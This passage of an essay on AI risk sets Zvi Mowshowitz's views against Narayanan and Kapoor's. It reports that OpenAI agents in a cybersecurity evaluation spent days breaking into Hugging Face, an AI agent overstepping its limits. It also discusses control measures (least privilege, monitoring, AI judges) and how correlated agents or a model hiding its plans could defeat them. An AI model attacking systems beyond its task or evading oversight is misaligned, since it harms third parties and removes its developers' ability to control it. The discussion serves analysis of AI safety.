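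In August 2025, after the release of GPT-5, Mowshowitz said in The Cognitive Revolution episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* that he now expected advanced AI to take modestly longer to arrive. But he thought the risk had grown, because of American policy on selling chips to China and alignment problems caused by reinforcement learning, in which developers train an AI by rewarding results. A later arrival would reassure him only if people used the extra time.

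### Evidence from mathematics and hacking

Mathematics and computer security offer some evidence about how capable AI can become. By August 2025, AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, according to The Cognitive Revolution. In spring 2026, *AI #165* reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 bugs in its Firefox browser with the help of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Mozilla judged Mythos as capable as the world's best security researchers, but said that a human researcher who was told where to look could have found any of the bugs.

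By Mozilla's account, Mythos did nothing in Firefox that experts couldn't have done. But experts hadn't done it, which fits Mowshowitz's point about effort, because an AI can gain a lot just by looking in more places than people have time for. Narayanan and Kapoor never denied that AI would far outdo people in some fields, and said only that such fields would be relatively few. Mathematics and the search for bugs are also a lot like chess, in that chance plays little part and nobody has to wait for an experiment on people. Success at them is therefore weak evidence of whether AI can forecast a war or persuade someone to hand over their savings.

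Mathematics is one of the easier fields to keep AI under control in. People can trust a proof that a computer has checked, even if they could never have found it themselves, and this kind of formal verification is one of the methods the essay lists. But nobody knows how to write a similar check for whether a company's strategy will benefit its customers or whether a new law will work.

The most serious test of control came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution that swarms of agents spent days attacking the site. METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research later investigated.

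Mowshowitz said he had not foreseen how careless people would be. The test environment had internet access, and nobody checked it for a week. On this account, OpenAI neglected least privilege and monitoring, two of the most ordinary precautions in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The incident therefore doesn't show that these precautions would have failed, but it does show that a leading developer may not use them, even when it has strong reasons to protect its reputation. A plan that relies on such precautions has to work even when developers are as negligent as they ordinarily are, and in this incident it did not.

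Mowshowitz cares more that the agents tried at all. If a company needs security controls to stop its own AI from hacking, he said, alignment has already failed. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that engineers build safeguards because components fail, and that a system can be safe even when some of them do. This is sound engineering when failures are independent. When swarms of agents join the same attack, their failures aren't independent, and using more copies of the same model as guards might not help much.

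The agents did not need to be superintelligent to do this. Mowshowitz thinks the model would have identified the attack as wrong if asked, but never considered the question. If he is right, one of the cheaper safeguards the essay suggests, an AI judge that reviews an agent's actions before it takes them, might have prevented the break-in. The judge would offer less protection against an AI that knew its makers would object and had learned to hide its plans.
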